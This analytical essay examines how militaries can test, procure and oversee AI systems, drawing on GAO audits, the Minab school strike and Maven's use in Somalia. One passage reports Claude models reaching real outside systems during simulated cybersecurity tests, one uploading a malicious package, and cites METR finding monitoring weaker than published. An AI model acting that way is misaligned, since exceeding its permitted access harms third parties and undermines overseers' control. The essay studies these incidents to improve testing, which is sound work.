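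Khlaaf and West start their argument with the risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer, helped develop modern risk analysis for nuclear power. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear plants of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should calculate the risk, while the public and its representatives decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies now do both, and justify looser limits by pointing to a race with China.

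They also accuse AI companies of changing what "safety" means. To a safety engineer, a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm in a particular setting, and a system that does exactly what its makers intended can still be unsafe. AI developers often use the word to mean "alignment" (getting a model to follow human intentions) or preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. An aligned model could still get civilians killed by faithfully ranking targets for a commander from an outdated map.

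Testing terms have also changed meaning. A safety case traditionally shows that a system meets a threshold set by someone else, but Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses the safety case to set the threshold. They also reject general benchmarks as evidence that a model is fit for military use. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody certifies a "generic vehicle". By the same reasoning, a high score on puzzles would not qualify a model to summarise patrol reports.

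They give the four safety integrity levels as an example of proper thresholds. Level 1 allows a system to fail between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed, and level 4 between 0.001 and 0.01 percent. By the formula for tests without a failure, an army needs 29 successful trials to show a failure rate below 10 percent, and about 30,000 to show one below 0.01 percent. It could run such trials on a narrow summarising job but not for "all lawful uses", because nobody can draw a random sample of everything an officer might ask.

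Khlaaf and West make a strong argument about evidence and who should decide, but it is weaker as a description of the established military process, because MIL-STD-882E has no threshold above which an official must reject a system. They also concede that societies can take years or decades to agree on thresholds. Until then, their position amounts to keeping these models out of safety-critical military work.

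One reply is that much military work is not safety-critical. The Air Force chatbot that GAO examined supports staff across the department, and using it to draft a leave roster does not require 30,000 trials first. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) likewise separates AI for military operations from AI for logistics, health services and personnel management. Khlaaf and West can accept this, since they insist that safety depends on the setting. The reply works for a chatbot that has no access to the map, but it is much less convincing for a tool that both drafts rosters and ranks vehicles.

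Another reply is that the army should compare the model with the people who would otherwise do the work. If tired analysts miss more mentions of civilians than the model does, keeping the model out could lead to more deaths. The Pentagon's evaluations of Claude already include comparisons with human responses, according to the district court. Khlaaf and West reject human performance as the threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways.

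Suppose an analyst misses 2 percent of the mentions of civilians, more or less at random, while the model misses only 1 percent, all in reports that quote a regional dialect. If a second, similar analyst reads the same reports, the two together miss about 0.04 percent. A second copy of the model misses the same 1 percent as the first. The model therefore does better than one analyst but far worse than two, and the civilians who speak the dialect bear all the risk from its mistakes. It is still worth comparing the model with people, since there is little reason to use a model that does worse than the existing staff. But the army should compare whole teams and look at each group of civilians separately.

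### What developers and evaluators can vouch for

An army that can't examine a model itself might rely on the developer's safety report or on an outside organisation's review. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about catastrophic risks. The reviews don't cover errors in patrol summaries, but they help show how much this kind of evidence can prove.

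In May 2026 METR examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on unpublished material from the company and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's later claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A military buyer who saw only the public report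 would therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

Anthropic's own September 2026 assessment points to a problem with testing. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models access to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had behaved recklessly and given too little weight to evidence that their surroundings were real.

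The drone's classifier gives the same picture the same score in a laboratory and over a battlefield, but a language model's input includes a description of its situation, which can change what it does. Military testers rely heavily on exercises and simulations, so they need to vary that description and check whether the model's behaviour changes. They should also physically disconnect the test network from real systems, because telling a model that "this is only a simulation" does not stop it from affecting any real systems it can reach.

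### Rights to inspect and retest

Goussac and Boulanin point out that the contract determines what a supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for particular failures. They say the buyer also needs its own capacity to test the supplier's claims. For the commander's language model, the army should try to obtain:

- a written list of jobs the model must do, with an acceptable error rate for each;
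- permission to test it before and after purchase, with questions the supplier never sees;
- the supplier's own test results, including the failures, and a description of the training data, under secrecy rules if necessary;
- access to the weights and internal calculations for its own engineers or an outside evaluator, at least after a serious incident;
- notice before the supplier replaces a model, and the right to keep running the old one until the new one has passed;
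- ownership of the logs and outputs, so that investigators can rerun a case and share what they find.

Several American agencies ran into problems because their contracts lacked such terms. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, and officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought an AI planning tool through an existing contract to save time, and then could not require the supplier to test it after the purchase. For another tool, which assesses disaster damage, the agency had not obtained the data rights it needed to share the outputs with other federal and state agencies.

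Access to the weights will probably be the hardest right to obtain, because the weights are the company's most valuable secret. One compromise could be to have an outside evaluator work on the company's premises. Full access would let engineers use interpretability methods to trace a fault, though it would not make the model readable.

The army also needs people who can use these rights. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Maven's officials held a two-day meeting about data rights with lawyers and contracting staff, but still wanted more training afterwards on what to put in a contract.

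## Are the processes followed in practice?

Test plans, safety cases and contract rights protect people only if someone has the time, knowledge and authority to use them. The American record is the easiest to check, because GAO audits the Pentagon for Congress and publishes most of its findings.

### Fewer people to check the tests

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983. The office oversees realistic trials of new weapons and reports to Congress every year. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, Hegseth expected this to save $300 million a year and make the office more efficient.

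The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense gives a higher starting figure, 126 posts, of which 106 were filled. Land warfare recovered least, going from 19 posts to 4 and then to 5. The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. By GAO's figures, there were therefore about three programmes per civilian post before the order and almost four in January 2026.

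The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made it more likely that soldiers would get weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or a merger with another programme, and GAO acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. Its findings concern the risk of missing faults, and it does not link any particular weapon failure to the cuts. But expertise matters a great deal when a weapon contains a learned component, because a tester who doesn't know that networks trained on radar images can rely on the background has no reason to ask for images from a new place.

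### Three people in ten posts

The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examines how well the department carries it out. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI and the office that runs the Responsible AI programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The armed services and defence agencies do most of the practical work, so those three people did not have to supervise all 378 uses themselves. The central office is supposed to give the services and agencies guidance and help them coordinate.

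Coordination had also lapsed. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The council has met again since, but still has no charter setting out who does what. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on the council and the staffing.

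GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). These answers show that a general principle can exist for years without becoming a requirement that a tester could check, although ten selected cases cannot establish how common these gaps are among the other 368.

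Britain relies more on officials' accounts of their own work. The officers who oversee AI under JSP 936 published a Responsible AI Senior Officers' Report in October 2025. The report shows outsiders who is accountable for the rules, but it is weaker evidence than an audit because the officers have an interest in the result. GAO can question junior staff as well as their superiors, and the people assessing individual weapons warned it about undocumented shortfalls.

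### The case for speed

Slow testing can also kill people, because if a better missile-warning system spends two extra years in trials, crews fly without it for that time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) puts the average time to deliver a first usable version at about 12 years for 79 major programmes, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. A classifier that took 12 years to reach soldiers would have been trained on images of an older generation of lorries.

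A single large test at the end of development is also worse for software than for an aircraft. Suppose a new version of the drone's classifier would cut the share of civilian lorries it mislabels from 1% to 0.5%. On a road with 200 civilian lorries a day, keeping the old version would mean one extra wrong label a day, or about 180 during a six-month test. If the army already has 3,000 suitable labelled pictures, it can run both versions on them in an afternoon. The comparison is worth making, because without it the army doesn't know that the new version is better.

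The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 pushes for speed. It calls for a "wartime footing" and an "AI first" fighting force, according to GAO, and requires Responsible AI to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. It also calls for new frontier models to be in use within 30 days of release and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office's move into the research and engineering branch had already given it a chance to work much faster.

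The 30-day target can be met for a narrow job. Checking one model's patrol summaries takes 1,000 hours, which six or seven full-time testers could complete within a month. The army would miss the target if several suppliers released models at once, or if it hadn't hired the testers.

The board's power is more worrying, because most of the safeguards for opaque AI are not in statutes. MIL-STD-882E is a Pentagon standard and Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of either. The law requires the operational test office to approve test plans for major programmes, but the office's staff told GAO they were concerned that the services might avoid some operational tests by using the "middle tier", a faster route for buying weapons. A waiver leaves the rule in place for other programmes, but the update of Directive 3000.09 that the president ordered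 in June 2026 can change the rule for all of them.

GAO agrees that the old way of testing is too slow, but its remedy is to test earlier and more often. Its December 2025 report recommends involving testers when a programme is first planned, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins and asking soldiers for feedback throughout. The Pentagon's policies for buying software already reflected some of this, but its policies for major weapons, which cost far more, mostly did not. GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the Pentagon accepted seven in full and five in part. In November 2025, Hegseth ordered the department to modernise its test facilities and reduce test oversight. Modern facilities could make good testing faster, but reducing oversight saves time only where the oversight was adding nothing, and a smaller test office is less able to identify those cases.

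### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, though some other estimates are lower.

The most detailed account of the decisions behind the strike comes from unnamed officials. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reported for CNN in July that senior commanders bypassed warnings in databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date, and approved strikes including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike,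 report reveals*, which relays CNN's reporting, the warnings were built into the platform that the military uses to develop targets.

Public evidence supports parts of this account. The school once belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. Satellite images analysed for The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and it had its own entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the neighbouring base on the same day, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to use that missile.

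Anonymous officials told several news organisations that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and blamed outdated target data. Accounts differ on what the military thought the building was. One person told The Washington Post that the target list described it as a factory, another mentioned an arms depot in the area, and Cohen's sources said the military believed the site was a naval base. President Trump has accepted that a mistake or old intelligence is "possible", but has doubted that there can ever be a conclusive report.

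The full findings could settle much of this. Members of Congress say an officer from outside the command that ran the strikes submitted a report in April. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had not published it. In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported a plan to withhold it until after the November midterm elections.

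### Old intelligence, lost staff and fast targeting

Old intelligence is the best supported of the possible causes. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note did not reach the database's users. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, writes in a letter to Hegseth that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target, and asks what formal procedure analysts have for challenging a target. The letter relies on public reporting for this history, so it does not independently confirm it.

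Rechecking the list before the war would have been manageable. If each target took an analyst an hour, 25 analysts could have rechecked 1,000 targets in a week. A former senior defence official told the Post that American planners had been preparing targets in Iran for decades. Time was therefore short in February at least partly because nobody had made these checks in quieter years. But three people familiar with the vetting also told the Post that the campaign's speed and scale might have kept older targets from getting an updated review.

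The staff cuts are better documented than their effect on this strike. Before the war, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's programme for preventing and responding to civilian harm. According to a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), the reductions at the regional and other combatant commands exceeded 90 percent, and specialists in civilian harm were removed from teams developing targets. US Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed to senators that its office for reducing civilian harm had gone from ten people to one, according to AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths*. He said the other nine were still working to reduce civilian casualties.

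Military commanders had opposed the cuts. Megan Rose, a ProPublica reporter who saw a poll of them, told NPR (2026) that they all wanted to keep a strong programme and believed it helped them do their jobs. The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had not fully implemented any of the required measures to limit civilian harm.

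These cuts can't explain why the school stayed on the list after 2019, because they came years later. They may have removed the last people likely to question its place there. Nobody has shown publicly that any of the lost staff would have reviewed this target, so their absence is only a plausible contributing cause.

It is well established that the military used Maven to propose and rank targets in the campaign, but not that Maven suggested the school. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI or other software had caused the mistake. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign who said that people were at fault. Outsiders cannot check their account without the inquiry's records.

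### Would a readable system have spared the school?

On the available evidence, the strike could have happened without an opaque learned component. If the reporting is right, the database would still have listed a military building at the school's address, and commanders would still have bypassed the warnings about old data, even if every weight in Maven's models had been as easy to read as the rule about canvas covers. Missiles would probably still have hit the school. The known errors were in a record that any analyst with access could read.

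Maven's ranking could still have contributed to the strike. If Maven put the school near the top of the list, and officers took the high rank as a sign that somebody had confirmed the target, an opaque ranking would have made a bad record more dangerous. Logs might show whether this happened, if they include the school's rank, the data Maven used and what the screen showed the officer who approved the strike.

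AI's speed may also have contributed, whether or not anyone could interpret the models. An army that can strike 1,000 targets in a day needs to check 1,000 records beforehand, and one of them may be a faulty record that an army limited to 50 strikes might never have reached. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions. Former officials interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) think the systems largely worked as programmed and people may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, adds that leaders confused the pace and scale of strikes with winning the war. Making the models easier to interpret would not solve either problem.

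Secrecy, the first of Burrell's three sources of opacity, has had a clearer effect. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, though the lessons might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. They also said that by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of a damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage and that the two could not run at the same time. Either way, the people choosing the next targets did not have a full explanation of the last mistake.

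### Maven in Somalia

A single disaster cannot show whether AI makes strikes more or less dangerous to civilians overall. Shabibi (2026) tries to answer that question for Somalia in *Maven's dawn*. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, conducted the investigation with The Intercept.

According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the US military brought Maven's image-recognition software to Baledogle, an air base in Somalia that its special forces used, in December 2017. The developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. American forces had been carrying out raids and drone strikes there for more than a decade, so Shabibi could use that date to compare civilian harm before and after the software arrived. Harm increased, and Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced it or made targeting more accurate.

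This is useful evidence against a confident claim that AI has already made American strikes safer, but much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes there. More strikes under looser rules could kill more civilians even if the software helped. In an invented example, strikes rise from 20 to 60 a year and civilian deaths rise from 10 to 24, so deaths per strike fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Better casualty reporting could also raise the count without any change in the strikes.

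A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes in the same months that did not, or compare Somalia with a country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven was absent. Both comparisons require knowing which strikes used Maven, which the Pentagon keeps classified. The Pentagon could make the first comparison with its own records.

Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A third, Barakat, lost an arm, and told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat. A vehicle detector cannot show whether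 they were one.

### Process or technology?

People who think established processes are enough can point to Minab, because the reported failures in the targeting system are of a kind that systems engineering is designed to find. A systems engineer who traced how an analyst's correction gets to the target list would have noticed that the 2019 note had no way to reach it, and would not have needed to understand neural networks to do so.

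But failure to follow the process explains only part of what went wrong. Commanders who bypassed the warnings ignored a check that existed. The missing link between the two databases was a fault in the system's design, and people could have obeyed every rule without the note ever reaching a commander. In the repeated revalidation, people apparently carried out a check and it gave the wrong answer. Telling staff to follow procedures would address the ignored warnings, but the other two failures call for a better procedure, such as one that blocks a target until somebody has compared its record with a recent picture.

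Minab therefore provides little evidence about whether the same processes could manage an opaque classifier. An engineer can repair a missing database link and confirm that notes now get through, but cannot repair a classifier's mistaken reliance on dirt tracks in the same direct way. The GAO reports show that the Pentagon had too few people to carry out some of its checks, which weakens any assurance that depends on them, but not how well those checks would work with enough people.

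The public record probably also undercounts the failures that opacity did cause. Reporters could investigate Minab because a school has walls, a playground and parents who know who was inside. If a model mislabels a lorry on an empty road and a missile destroys the lorry, there may be no picture from before the strike and nobody to dispute the label. Survivors who come forward may not know that AI was involved. Maven's part in the attack on Barakat's vehicle became public only in 2026, seven years after the attack.
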